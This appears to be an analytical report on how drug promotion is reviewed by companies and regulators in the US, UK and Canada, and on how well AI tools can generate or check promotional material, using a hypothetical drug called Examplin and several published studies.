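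A general chatbot is harder for the FDA to deal with. If a patient asks what compounded semaglutide is, the chatbot might well reply that the drug has the same active ingredient as Wegovy, which is almost exactly the claim the FDA objected to on medvi.io. No seller has made that claim to the patient, so the FDA has nobody to send its usual letter to. The reply may not be misleading, particularly if the chatbot adds that the FDA hasn't approved the compounded version. If an affiliate pasted the same reply into an advertisement, it would become promotion, and leaving out that caveat would matter to the FDA.

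The Federal Trade Commission's powers reach beyond drug promotion. Foley's *Health Care Marketing Enforcement* describes the agency's settlement with NextMed, a telehealth company, over its weight-loss marketing. But that case concerned a seller's own marketing. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that she can stop taking methotrexate, its developer has not sold her anything, and it is much less clear that the error counts as a deceptive commercial practice.

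Holding developers responsible would still be useful, because they can correct many answers at once. The FDA's letter to Medvi dealt with one website out of dozens selling similar products. A developer could change every conversation by adding one line of caution to its chatbot's instructions, though in the Mount Sinai experiment the models still failed in 44% of cases with such a line. It could also train the model to guess less often. OPDP's rules don't currently require developers to do either.

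Some false claims come from people who hide their identity. AAP FactCheck's *AI doctors targeting Australians on Facebook* found pages for non-existent doctors, with white coats and qualifications, that gave out medical advice and even treatments. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes social media accounts that used AI-altered videos of real doctors and academics to promote supplements. In one video, a professor who had spoken at a conference about health inequality appeared to discuss "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause. He isn't an expert on menopause and had not said this.

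OPDP does not oversee supplements, but the practical difficulty would be the same with a prescription drug. Even when the FDA knows who sells a compounded drug, it may not know who makes it. In its June letter to Medica Weight Loss (FDA, 2026), the agency suggested that the company identify its suppliers in its reply. With an anonymous account, there may be no company to ask. The platform is then the most obvious party to approach, as the attorneys general did when they wrote to Meta.

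## How does medical, legal and regulatory review work, and what does it miss?

Established drug companies use medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review to stop errors like those on Medvi's tablet bottle before the public sees them. A doctor or other scientist, a lawyer and a specialist in FDA rules check each piece of promotion. US law does not generally require this review, but Chambers calls it best practice. Companies do it because the FDA holds them responsible for what they release and seldom checks it beforehand.

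### "Works from week one"

Suppose Examplin's marketing team learns that patients hate waiting for arthritis drugs to take effect. The team writes a brief asking an advertising agency for a patient brochure with the message that Examplin acts fast. The agency's copywriter proposes the headline "Works from week one".

The copywriter then has to tie each claim to a reference. Dankiewicz's *Time to Review Your Promotional Review?* describes this process from inside a drug company. Its sample checklist includes an item code and date, marked-up references that reviewers can open, and a check of spelling, grammar and format. For the headline, the copywriter marks a graph in the published trial report. At week one, symptoms had eased by at least a fifth in 9% of the Examplin group and 6% of the placebo group.

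The medical reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the claim. With 300 patients in each group, a difference of 27 patients against 18 could easily be chance (p is about 0.16). A reference can also be real and relevant but too weak to support the claim. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities* (2026) describes an exhibit panel for the myeloma drug Hemady that cited company data to suggest that patients took it more reliably than the generic version. The FDA pointed out that the study compared 43 patients on Hemady with 3,775 on the generic.

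The regulatory reviewer asks whether the claim fits the label and the FDA's rules. Examplin's label reports results only at six months, but according to Chambers, a company may promote how soon a drug starts to act even if the label doesn't mention it, provided the evidence is sound and the piece discloses its limits. The reviewer's bigger objection is to "works", which suggests that the drug works for everyone. She also checks that the brochure mentions methotrexate and displays the infection warning prominently enough.

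The lawyer asks who could sue the company. A competitor that has lost business can sue over false advertising, and the maker of a rival drug might read "from week one" as a claim that its own product is slower. The lawyer also checks for copyright and trademark problems and for payments that could count as kickbacks.

At the joint meeting, marketing offers "Starts working from week one", which has the same problem. The medical reviewer suggests week four instead, because the researchers had planned in advance to compare the groups then, and more patients had responded on Examplin than on placebo. The final version is a worse headline, and marketing may well object to it: "At week four, 22% of patients taking Examplin with methotrexate had responded, compared with 14% taking methotrexate and a placebo".

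FDA rules don't specify who can veto a piece, so each company decides in its own written procedures. Commonly, all three reviewers have to approve a piece, so any of them can block it. If they can't settle a dispute, it goes to more senior managers, who may overrule a reviewer and accept the risk on the company's behalf. In a survey by Gottlieb and Overton (2024), in *Medical promotional review*, only 7.7% of reviewers reported training in negotiation.

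After the meeting, the ad agency revises the brochure. A proofreader checks that the agency made every change, so the committee often doesn't need to review it again. The company files the final version with the FDA, along with the current label, by the day it first uses the brochure. Many companies also set an expiry date, after which someone has to review the brochure again.

A piece can go out of date before it expires. If the FDA added a new warning to Examplin's label eight months later, the company would have to find and replace every brochure that lacked it, including copies in sales representatives' cars. ProPharma's *Decoding FDA’s Recent Advertising Enforcement Actions* (2025) also advises companies to withdraw material that they filed but never used, since they could otherwise get a letter about an advertisement that never ran. It suggests that they consider telling the FDA when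 they discontinue a piece.

### Days, rounds and volume

Most figures on the speed of review come from businesses that sell software or services to make it faster. *From Checkpoint to Input* (2026), by the marketing agency Klick, collects several of these figures and adds Klick's own, which cover 40,144 submissions for 110 clients. Vodori, a software vendor, published its own in *Why every life science company should benchmark their medical legal regulatory review*.

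| Who produced the figure | Average time | Approved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Veeva, software vendor, 2021 | 21 days | 74% |
| EY, consultancy with its own review tool, 2024 | 24 days | Not given |
| Vodori, software vendor, 2025 | 14.8 days | 56% by legal, 65% by regulatory, 67% by medical |
| Klick, marketing agency, 2020 to 2026 | Not given | At least 88% of submissions |

The rows measure slightly different things, so the differences between them are weak evidence of which companies are quicker. In Vodori's data, a job went through 1.5 rounds of review on average, and review itself took 7.6 of the 14.8 days. Both the review time and the total were a day longer than in 2024. Lawyers were the least likely to approve a piece on first review, and Vodori's *How does review time differ by role during the PRC process* notes that promotional review probably competes with several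 more urgent tasks for a lawyer's time.

Klick says its pieces need about half as much rework as Veeva's average because its regulatory experts join before the creative work starts. That is plausible, and Dankiewicz also recommends early involvement for videos and other complex pieces. But Klick sells this approach, and it is comparing its own clients with Veeva's customers.

None of these figures measures accuracy. A piece may pass first time because the draft was good or because the reviewers were lenient. A company that cut its average from 21 days to 10 would look better on every line of the table even if it had started approving pieces it used to stop.

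In 2024 the FDA received more than 150,000 promotional pieces, or about 600 every working day, in over 70,000 submissions. In 2022 it received over 140,000 pieces, according to the FDA's *The Brief Summary*. Companies will have reviewed more pieces than the FDA received, because they didn't submit the drafts they rejected.

### What gets past the reviewers

Gottlieb and Overton asked 556 drug and device companies how they staff medical review, and 42 replied. Of these, 15% had someone whose main job was to review promotion. Most often the task fell to a medical director, who also has clinical and research work. Among reviewers without a dedicated role, 30% spent at least ten hours a week on it. Formal training was offered at 62% of the companies, and 69% added no medical staff for review when they launched a drug, which is when there is most to check. Gottlieb and Overton warn that this leads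 to rushed reviews. The percentages are rough because few companies replied and Gottlieb and Overton work for a firm that sells review services, but they fit the complaint that people do reviews between other jobs.

Reusing approved claims saves time, but a claim approved in one context can mislead in another. Many companies keep a core claims document listing each approved claim with its references, and Klick's software offers writers approved claims as they draft. Suppose the social media team takes "22% of patients had responded at week four" from Examplin's list and puts it under a clip of a woman opening a jam jar. The committee approved those words in a brochure that gave the placebo figure and the infection warning beside them. The new post should also go through review, but a busy reviewer who recognises the sentence may not reconsider it.

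Context can also change after approval. Eli Lilly designed two television commercials for its migraine drug Emgality to run alongside others, but did not tell the FDA this when it filed them. The FDA judged the two on their own and objected. The Pink Sheet reported that the agency posted the objection and a letter closing the matter at the same time. Lilly's reviewers may have considered the whole set and found it balanced.

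The most serious weakness is probably that reviewers check claims one at a time, while the FDA also judges the piece as a whole. A 2025 commercial for the schizophrenia drug Cobenfy, from a unit of Bristol Myers Squibb, said it "showed overall improvement across a range of schizophrenia symptoms". Overlapping circles on screen were labeled "positive symptoms", such as hallucinations, and "negative symptoms", such as withdrawal from other people. The trials' main measure was a scale covering both, so a reviewer who compared the sentence with the trial report could reasonably have approved it.

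The FDA objected that the commercial suggested an effect on each group of symptoms, which the trials were not designed to show. The circles conveyed this at least as much as the sentence did. The trials' patients were in an acute phase of the illness, which makes it hard to tell whether negative symptoms have really improved.

Sometimes a promotion implies a claim without stating it, so reviewers have no sentence to check. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Don't Stop Me Now* (2026) describes an FDA letter about the pill version of an existing drug. The FDA took the emphasis on the pill as a claim that it was safer or more effective than the other form, but the company had tested the pill only against a placebo. The law firm advises reviewers to check taglines and visual themes against the label, as well as written claims, and then to consider the overall impression.

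That last step is hard because, by the end of a review, everyone in the room has read the trial report and knows what the smiling patient is supposed to mean, while a viewer at home doesn't. It is also unclear who is responsible for it. Gottlieb and Overton assign the net impression to the medical reviewer, but Dankiewicz's account of the three roles doesn't mention it. In Vodori's experience, reviewers who are unsure where their responsibility ends either comment on everything or leave decisions to someone else.

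Early review can make this worse. A committee can save the cost of filming an unusable commercial by approving the script and storyboard first, but a storyboard doesn't include the music or pacing, which were among the FDA's complaints in 2025. Someone also has to watch the finished commercial with sound.

Some promotion may never reach the committee. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter about a social media post by the chief executive of Sprout Pharmaceuticals, which makes Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in some premenopausal women. The post called Addyi "the Sex Pill for Women" and mentioned no risks, and the company hadn't filed the post with the agency. Interviews are even harder to review because the committee can't approve answers to questions that haven't been asked. Of everything in the September 2025 warning letters to manufacturers, Levy and Wicks were most troubled that the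 FDA treated outside programmes as promotion.

### A named signatory in Britain and an outside reviewer in Canada

In Britain, the industry's code requires one person to take responsibility for promotional material. Under PMCPA's *Clause 8*, a company can't issue the material until a doctor or a UK-registered pharmacist has certified its final form. A dentist can certify it if the product is only for dental use. The signatory can't be the person who developed the material, and the company must give signatories' names and qualifications to the regulator and the industry's own authority in advance.

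The signatory certifies that they have examined the piece and believe it follows the advertising rules, is consistent with the drug's authorisation and presents the facts fairly and truthfully. The company must renew the certificate at least every two years while the material is in use, and keep it for at least three years after the last use. Under this system, the doctor who signed for the Examplin film would have had to watch the final cut. If the agency later changed the music, the certificate would no longer cover the film.

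A named signatory has more reason to refuse than a committee member who expects two colleagues to catch any mistake. But the signatory works on the company's behalf, and breaches still occur. The authority lists 12 recent rulings on alleged breaches of the certification requirement. It upheld nine of the complaints at least in part, including cases against AstraZeneca and Organon. The list doesn't distinguish between companies that skipped certification, companies that changed a piece afterwards and signatories who approved something they shouldn't have. It also doesn't show how often certification works, because nobody complains about an advertisement that a signatory refused to sign.

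In Canada, an outside reviewer, the independent non-profit Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board (PAAB), checks drug advertising before release. For advertising to health professionals, Health Canada, the national regulator, recognises advance clearance only from PAAB. Approved pieces carry PAAB's logo.

A PAAB reviewer has no sales target for Examplin and no colleagues waiting for the brochure, which ought to help with claims like "works from week one", where the company's own reviewers come under pressure to compromise. An outsider may not judge pictures any better, since they would also have the references in front of them. The board is funded by fees from the companies whose advertisements it checks, but as the only recognised service it has little risk of losing them to a more lenient competitor. To find out whether Canadian advertisements are more accurate, researchers would have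 to audit a sample from each country against the same criteria.

### The FDA's advisory comments

The nearest American equivalent is advisory comments, the voluntary advice that OPDP gives on drafts. For a new drug, OPDP gives priority to a small set of core launch materials. According to RAPS's *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, these include one main piece and one advertisement for professionals, the same for consumers, and the product websites, all with page limits. OPDP aims to reply within 45 business days, and the company should not use the claims while it waits.

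The 45 days don't include time that OPDP spends consulting the FDA's medical reviewers, and it is most likely to consult them about claims that aren't in the label, such as Examplin's week-four claim. Many marketing teams would rather take the risk than wait that long for a brochure that MLR review could approve in two or three weeks.

FDA's *Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) Metrics* shows that OPDP completed only 13 core launch reviews in the six months to March 2024, about four in five of them within 45 days. OPDP also comments on other material, including television commercials, but most of the 150,000 pieces a year almost certainly reach the public with only the company's own review. OPDP lost its policy division in April 2025, which ProPharma thought might slow its advisory work.

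Comments help only if the company follows them. The FDA had already raised similar concerns with four of the five manufacturers that received letters in 2025 before the September crackdown.

| Drug | Letter in 2025 | Earlier contact | What the FDA objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemady, for myeloma | February | None mentioned | Exhibit panel without risks |
| Lytgobi, for bile duct cancer | March | Advisory comments, 2022 | Survival claims from a single-arm trial |
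| Soaanz, for fluid retention | April | Advisory comments, 2022 | Unsupported claims of superiority |
| Nextstellis, a contraceptive | April | Advisory comments | Claims of lower risk than similar pills |
| Addyi, for low sexual desire | May | Warning letter, 2020 | Post without risks |

Of the three letters that followed advisory comments, only the one about Soaanz was a warning letter. Soaanz is a new version of torsemide, an old drug that makes patients pass more urine. Its maker, Sarfez, claimed on websites, in a pamphlet and on an exhibit panel that it caused "no excessive urination" and suited people whose bladder problems got worse on generic drugs of this type. Two OPDP staff saw the pamphlet at a cardiology conference in April 2024. In *Sarfez Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2025), FDA said it had commented on draft promotion for the drug in May 2022 and was concerned that the company was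 still presenting Soaanz as better than its competitors.

The evidence was a study comparing Soaanz with an older brand of torsemide. Over 23 hours, people produced an average of 4,369 millilitres of urine on Soaanz and 4,552 on the older brand, a difference of 4%. A chart in the pamphlet showed the first two hours, when Soaanz produced less, and hours eight to 13, when it produced slightly more. It left out hours two to eight, when Soaanz also produced more. The exhibit panel had a small disclaimer that began "Inferential claim", but the FDA said it did not correct the impression.

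A medical reviewer who opened the reference would have noticed the missing six hours. But we may not learn much about MLR review from this case, because Sarfez might not have had any. The FDA addressed its letter to the founder, who was also president and chief executive, and Sarfez had not filed any of the material.

Nextstellis is a better test. Its maker had filed the offending material, a set of slides for speakers at promotional events. Arnall Golden Gregory's *OPDP Is Still Standing* (2025) infers that there were at least 41 slides. The FDA also read the speaker notes, and objected to words such as "unique" and "low impact" that made the drug's oestrogen sound safer than others. The company released the slides even though OPDP had earlier commented on how its drafts presented serious risks.

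Lytgobi's promotion had passed an even stronger check on paper. The FDA had granted the drug accelerated approval, a faster route to market. Chambers explains that companies must send the FDA their promotional material for such drugs before using it, at least 30 days ahead once the launch period is over. The FDA doesn't necessarily approve this material or even read it closely.

The four-out-of-five figure shows that FDA comments don't guarantee compliance, but not how often they work. The FDA probably finds it easier to justify a letter to a company it has already warned, and companies that took the advice aren't in the count. The same figure can't be worked out for the September letters because most of them, ProPharma noticed, omitted the section where the FDA normally mentions earlier correspondence.

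### Did the faults in the letters pass review?

Many of the letters went to companies that surely run MLR review. FDA's *Untitled Letters* includes GSK and Daiichi Sankyo among the recipients, and others went to AstraZeneca, Novo Nordisk and Bristol Myers Squibb. Companies of that size are very unlikely to put a drug on national television without their doctors and lawyers seeing the commercial first, so the faults the FDA cited in those commercials probably got through review. Nearly all of these faults concern pictures, pace, or an accurate statement that gives the wrong idea, and hardly any concern a wrong number.

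A problem can pass review even if a reviewer notices it. A reviewer may have objected to the Amvuttra whale-watching trip and lost the argument. That argument would have been difficult to win in 2024, because the FDA received more than 150,000 promotional pieces that year and sent five letters. A marketing director could fairly say that the odds of a letter were about one in 30,000. The odds must have been higher for a national commercial than for a leaflet, but they were still low.

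The FDA's standard may also have changed after the review. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026) describes a recent untitled letter that, in the law firm's view, directly contradicts a warning letter from more than 20 years ago, in which the FDA accepted that factual statements about an approved use are not misleading. A reviewer who relied on the old letter made no mistake by the standards of the time. Levy and Wicks noticed that 40 of the September 2025 letters appear to have been signed within about 15 minutes. The FDA could have prepared them carefully over weeks, but they don't look like 40 separate decisions.

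Some companies evidently still think their reviewers were right. Ehrlich (2025), in *FDA 9/9 Letters Update*, followed 27 brands whose television commercials drew FDA letters on September 9. Three months later, 11 were still running what seemed to be the same commercials. Nine had left television, four had revised their commercials and three had made new ones. Ehrlich writes for the advertising industry and thinks the FDA's use of net impression is arbitrary, so he is inclined to see defiance. Some of the 11 may have been negotiating changes.

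The bigger gap in the evidence is that it leaves out the material that review stopped. Suppose one company's agencies produce 200 misleading drafts a year and its reviewers catch 190, while another company's agencies produce 20 and its reviewers catch ten. Each company releases ten misleading pieces, and if the FDA objects to one in ten, each gets one letter. An outsider couldn't tell from the letters that the first company's reviewers caught 95% of the misleading drafts and the second's caught half.

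The letters can show which faults survive review, but not how well review works. They probably under-represent the faults that review catches best, such as invented references and wrong numbers.

Companies could measure this themselves. Their review systems store rejected drafts and reviewers' comments, so the companies could count which faults reviewers caught at each stage. They could also slip test pieces with known faults into the queue, such as a missing contraindication, a chart with six hours of data removed or a film that implies a cure, and see which ones reviewers approved.

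## Can review cope with AI-generated material, and can AI do part of it?

Reviewers were already busy before generative AI made drafts easy to produce. "We are drowning in ads and promotional advertising," Virginia Foley, chief executive of Compliance Forward, told a conference of regulatory specialists in March 2026. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that she blamed new channels such as TikTok and advertisements personalised for particular doctors, and said regulatory budgets were not growing to match.

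She also uses AI to shape copy and keep up with the volume. Eglovitch's account gives no counts, so it doesn't show how much of the extra material comes from AI or how typical her experience is. Jason Cober of ProPharma, who spent eight years at OPDP, told the same conference that companies have to guess what the FDA thinks. The agency's January 2025 guidance on AI covers drug development but not promotion.

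Companies use AI for checking too. A company's general counsel said at the Food and Drug Law Institute's 2026 conference that practitioners already use it for promotional review (Turow, 2026, *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*). Roche worked with university researchers on a related tool that answers employees' questions about regulations and internal procedures (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026, *RegGuard*). Its tests measured whether the answers were relevant and grounded in the documents, so they don't show whether it could spot a misleading advertisement.

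### 120 versions of one post

Suppose Examplin's marketing team wants a social media post with a choice of three headlines, four pictures, five audiences and two formats. A designer might once have made two or three versions, but with generative AI the team could have all 120 combinations the same day. If each of the three reviewers spent 15 minutes on each version, reviewing that one post would take 90 hours in total.

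Virginia Foley proposes handling the volume with "atomic content", which means breaking a message into small approved units and assembling them into posts, emails and commercials. The team would have only 14 units to review. Everyone would use the same wording for the infection warning, and if the label changed, the company could correct one unit and trace every post that contained it. Checking a reference once instead of 120 times saves work, and it doesn't weaken the review if the claim means the same thing everywhere.

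But the choice of audience can change what an approved sentence means. "Ask your doctor about Examplin" is harmless in a post for people whom methotrexate has not helped enough. Under the line "Just diagnosed with rheumatoid arthritis?", it suggests that newly diagnosed patients should take the drug, which the label doesn't support. A reviewer could have approved both lines separately. The advertiser could also create this problem without changing the original post, by paying a platform to show it to people who have just searched for the symptoms. AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising* lists "algorithm-driven targeted advertising" among the subjects the FDA plans to oversee.

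Changing the format of approved material can also invalidate the approval. Arnall Golden Gregory advises companies to present risks in the same medium as benefits, with spoken risks for spoken benefits. If a video tool turned an approved claim into a voiceover but left the approved warning as text, the video would not follow this advice. The firm adds that disclaimers don't protect a company if the overall impression is misleading, so attaching an approved disclaimer to every version wouldn't solve the problem.

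Reviewers could check every pair, but the 14 parts make 71 pairs, and a fault may appear only when three or four parts are combined. It would be better to restrict what the software can combine. The company could lock the response rate, the placebo figure and the infection warning into one unit, allow only calm pictures, and review a random sample of finished posts. This would sacrifice some of the personalisation that marketing wanted.

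Modules don't help with a chatbot that writes each reply itself, because there is no finished piece to approve. The company can only test many replies before launch and keep checking its replies afterwards.

More versions would also reach the FDA. The agency already receives thousands of promotional packages each month, as Buntz (2025) noted in *Why FDA's Elsa AI tool was inevitable (and just the beginning)*. If companies had made ten versions of every tenth piece and filed them all, the FDA would have received 285,000 pieces in 2024 instead of 150,000.

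### Checking claims against a label or a rule

The most relevant test used the FDA's own labels. In 2024, Lopez-Martinez had Claude 3 Sonnet answer 2,000 questions about 100 randomly chosen prescription drugs, then split its answers into short claims, about 28 per answer (*Trustworthiness in Medical Product Question Answering by Large Language Models*). To test the model as a checker, Lopez-Martinez paired each of 453 claims with the right drug's label and with the label of another drug chosen at random. A person and the model each marked whether each label supported the claim.

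The model caught 81% of the unsupported claims and correctly passed 93% of the supported ones, which is encouraging for an old model with no special training. However, most of the unsupported claims were presumably true statements paired with the wrong drug's label. It is much easier to see that an antidepressant's label doesn't support a claim about blood clots than to see that "works from week one" is an exaggeration. The results also don't show how well the model did on numbers.

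Small error rates add up over a whole answer. The published scores imply that the model wrongly flagged as unsupported about 3% of the claims that were not. Lopez-Martinez's method rejects an answer if one claim fails. With 28 claims per answer, it would reject roughly half of all sound answers if the errors were independent.

The method also misses omissions. It splits a text into claims and checks each one, so it would not detect a missing boxed warning. "45% of patients improved" would pass without the placebo figure because the label contains the 45%.

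A list of requirements deals with this better, because a checker can look for each required item. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026) tested this approach at the bank Capital One in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*. For example, marketing for an account must disclose its fees and, if the bank waives a fee at first, the date the fee starts. This is similar to the FDA's requirement that promotion present a drug's risks along with its benefits.

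Real violations are scarce, so the researchers had a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite compliant drafts to break a particular requirement while changing as little else as possible. The same model then repaired the altered drafts. They trained two much smaller models, with about one billion and three billion parameters, to decide whether a draft broke a given requirement. The final test had 4,324 pairs of a draft and a requirement, and the draft broke the requirement in half of them.

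The best version of the larger model was right 66.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It found 74% of the violations, but its other scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about 41% of the sound drafts. One version of the smaller model found 92% of the violations but, by the same calculation, also flagged about 92% of the sound drafts. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor who advertises only the share of violations its tool finds.

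Before this check, another program chose the 50 most relevant of 460 requirements for each draft. These included, on average, 89% of the requirements that applied, so the checker could not catch violations of the other 11%. Together the two steps might catch about two thirds of violations. Larger models would probably do better, as Purpura and colleagues expect. But Llama also labelled which drafts were violations, with no human check described, so even a perfect score would show only agreement with Llama.

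### Finding advertisements and sorting pages

In nine of its 2025 letters to manufacturers, the FDA objected that the company had not filed its material. To catch unfiled material, a regulator first has to recognise that a post is promotion. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial language models on this task, using 1,143 Instagram posts by influencers in the Netherlands. Of these, 592 were disclosed advertisements, 127 were undisclosed ones and 424 were ordinary posts. The researchers removed labels such as "#ad" before asking the models which posts were advertising.

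The best result was an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of advertisements found with the share of flags that were correct, and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical program that counted words and phrases scored slightly less, at 0.88. On the 95 posts where human experts had disagreed or been unsure, the models' scores fell by more than ten points and the simple program's fell by more than 30.

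Adding the text of the Dutch advertising code to the prompt did not reliably improve these decisions, but it improved the explanations. The share of explanations that cited no rule fell from about 80% to less than 6%, although many of the citations were still unclear. A senior legal scholar who examined four of the explanations in detail compared them to the work of a weak first-year law student. Citations matter because a copywriter can't fix a draft, and a regulator can't defend a letter, without knowing which rule was broken.

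The models also received only the text of each post, although an influencer's picture may reveal the sponsorship. Their task was to identify which posts were advertisements, not which were misleading.

The largest project used models to sort material for human reviewers. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, processed 56,198 pages from 84 websites. Fixed rules and a cheaper model selected 18,215 pages for close examination and gave the rest lower priority. This examination produced 35,998 notes about passages that might need attention, and the system queued 21,452 of them for human review.

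If each case took ten minutes, one person would need about two years to clear the queue, which is much less time than reading every page carefully would take. Nobody knows how many of the notes identify real errors. In 4,631 of them, the system could not find the quoted passage in the saved text of the page.

Möller also had another model examine 300 of the lower-priority pages, mostly chosen because they seemed more likely to have problems. It found a possible reason for review on 100 of them, but on only one of the 30 pages from the group with few warning signs. This is a good way to look for what a filter misses, though the one-in-three figure doesn't apply to all 37,983 because the sample favored risky pages.

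Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, then judged 182 of the flagged cases. They agreed on 75.8% of them, compared with about 48% expected by chance. They agreed mostly on which cases needed checking against a source and which had little value. Of the eight cases the Anthropic model marked as worth keeping for review, the DeepSeek model marked only one the same way and rated five as having low value. No independent expert judged the cases, so the agreement doesn't show whether the models were accurate.

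### Which objections a checker could catch

The table compares the objections in the FDA's letters with these tests.

| Objection | How a checker could find it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxed warning or contraindication | Look for each required item | Bank disclosures (Purpura and colleagues) |
| Unsupported claim or number | Compare it with the label and references | Claims paired with drug labels (Lopez-Martinez) |
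| Use broader than the label | Compare patients, disease and companion drugs with the indication | Unapproved diseases only (Lopez-Martinez) |
| Promotion not filed | Recognise it as advertising and search the filings | Influencer posts (Gui and colleagues) |
| Risks less prominent than benefits | Compare size, colour, position and timing | None |
| Misleading pictures or overall impression | Judge the finished piece as a viewer would | None |

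Missing risks should be the easiest problem to check for automatically. A company could list Examplin's required warnings once, and a program could look for them in every draft. This would catch the worst omissions, such as a post with no risk information. It would be less useful for warnings that are present but inadequate, such as "certain medical conditions" in place of a named contraindication.

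The program Lopez-Martinez built to detect recommendations for unapproved uses checked only the disease. It would have passed "Just diagnosed with rheumatoid arthritis?" because the drug is approved for that disease.

AI may struggle to judge how prominently a warning is displayed. Cober asked ChatGPT and Claude to evaluate an FDA warning letter, and neither noticed that the FDA had underlined some of the text for emphasis. One informal trial with unspecified versions proves little, but it illustrates the risk of missing formatting. A tool that extracts the words from a web page before checking them can't distinguish an infection warning in pale grey from one in bold red. Current models can process images directly, so developers could avoid this problem by supplying an image of the page.

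None of these studies tested whether a model could judge the whale-watching trip in the Amvuttra commercial or the music in the Turalio video. This is a serious gap because, as Life Science Leader reported, OPDP's letters are increasingly based on a promotion's overall impression. A model might judge that well. Testing it would require finished commercials, with and without known faults, and ratings from ordinary viewers, since FDA letters alone would not provide reliable examples of acceptable commercials.

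### A worked example with 1,000 drafts

Suppose a company has 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, and uses a checker that finds 80% of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. These rates are invented, and they are far better than those in the Capital One test.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound drafts | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

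More than half of the 170 alarms are false, even though the checker correctly passes 90% of sound drafts, because sound drafts outnumber faulty ones nine to one. With the Capital One model's rates, the company would get 443 alarms, 74 of them real.

The effect on staffing depends on whether people also review the 830 drafts that pass. If they review only the flagged drafts, they have 83% less to read, but 20 faulty drafts go out unless someone catches them by chance. That may be no worse than the existing process, because nobody has measured how many faults tired human reviewers miss. If people read everything, the company saves little time, although the flags may help them concentrate on the right passages.

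Extra output can also use up the time saved. A team that used to read 1,000 drafts could handle 5,000, since the checker would flag only 850 for them to read. But if a tenth of the drafts were still faulty, 100 faulty pieces would pass instead of 20. The error rate would be the same and the reviewers no busier, but the public would see five times as many misleading advertisements.

The checker becomes less useful as drafts improve. If only ten of the 1,000 drafts were faulty, it would catch eight and raise 99 false alarms. With about 12 of every 13 alarms false, a reviewer may start dismissing them without much thought, including the real ones.

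Where faults are common, most alarms are real. When the FDA announced its crackdown in September 2025, it cited a review in which every pharmaceutical social media post highlighted benefits but only 33% mentioned harms. Some of the posts that left out harms may have been lawful reminders. But if two thirds of 1,000 posts were faulty, the same checker would raise about 570 alarms, and 94% of them would be real. An automatic check therefore makes more sense for finding bad posts that nobody reviewed than for checking drafts that doctors and lawyers have already corrected.

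### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

The 80% in the example assumes that the checker is equally good at finding every fault. That is doubtful if a similar model wrote the drafts, because a model that treats "Examplin improves symptoms" as a fair summary of a trial will probably accept the same sentence when asked to check it. Earlier experiments found that models rated general scientific claims more highly than laypeople did, and rated treatments more favourably when an abstract contained spin. In Lopez-Martinez's test, Claude 3 Sonnet both wrote and judged the claims, but pairing them with the wrong labels created errors that the model had not made itself.

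A second checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 100 faulty drafts. About four would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, and all 20 would if they missed the same drafts. Two models from different companies probably fall somewhere between, and Möller warns that shared training data can make their agreement look more reassuring than it should.

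Outdated knowledge is a simple example. If the FDA approved a rival to Examplin after both models were trained, the writer could still call Examplin "the only tablet approved for" its use, and the checker could miss the error. Möller tried to reduce this problem by keeping a register of recent legal and medical changes that triggered a check against the source. For drugs, the company should give the checker the current labels, including those of rival drugs, rather than rely on what the model learned in training.

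Copywriters could also make things worse by asking the AI to revise each draft until the alarm stops. Some revisions would fix the fault, but others would only reword it so that the checker no longer detected it, and the human reviewer would then receive a faulty draft with a clean report. Companies could guard against this by keeping the original alarm attached to the draft and having people read a random sample of the drafts that passed.

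### What the FDA has said about its own AI

In September 2025 the FDA said it had begun using AI to monitor and check drug advertising, but AgencyIQ noted that the agency gave no details. Latham & Watkins thought AI could help make up for OPDP's reduced staff but might also make factual errors in the agency's letters more likely. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Crackdown on Deceptive Ads* questioned whether software was supposed to replace the staff the government had cut that April.

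At the Food and Drug Law Institute conference in 2026, FDA officials acknowledged using AI in connection with untitled and warning letters about promotion, Turow reports. Officials had previously said publicly that the agency did not use AI for enforcement or external communications. In her account, they did not say whether it finds the advertisements, compares them with labels or drafts the letters. The risks differ because a person can discard a false alarm from a search tool, but a mistake in a draft letter may survive if the reviewer trusts the text.

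The FDA launched its general AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* describes the 2026 version, which can run on top of a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Elsa can turn scanned images into searchable text, which could help with small print, but none of the listed features is for judging film or music. The FDA says Elsa isn't connected to the internet and uses "refreshed secure web data", so it is unclear whether Elsa or some other tool would search social media.

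Officials described their approach as "human in the lead" and said AI was not making regulatory decisions, though they would not rule that out in future. Hogan Lovells expects AI to make misleading promotion easier to find. Cober was more cautious in March, saying "We don't know how they are using Elsa" and advising companies to ask.

The FDA has published no accuracy figures for its advertising tools. Officials did give a figure of 98% for redacting confidential information in documents the agency releases to the public. That figure is little evidence of how well the advertising tools work, because identifying a trade secret is very different from deciding whether a smiling patient implies a cure.

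Steven Musser, an FDA official responsible for food research, described two weaknesses of AI that would matter in reviewing drug promotion. AI may report that 100 papers support a conclusion and three oppose it, without considering which studies were better. That would matter in a case like Anktiva's, where OPDP's objection to the survival figures depended entirely on the quality of the evidence. AI output can also vary from one query to the next, so two companies could get different treatment for the same claim. Another official, Tiffany Branch, said that AI brings its own bias to enforcement, as human reviewers do.

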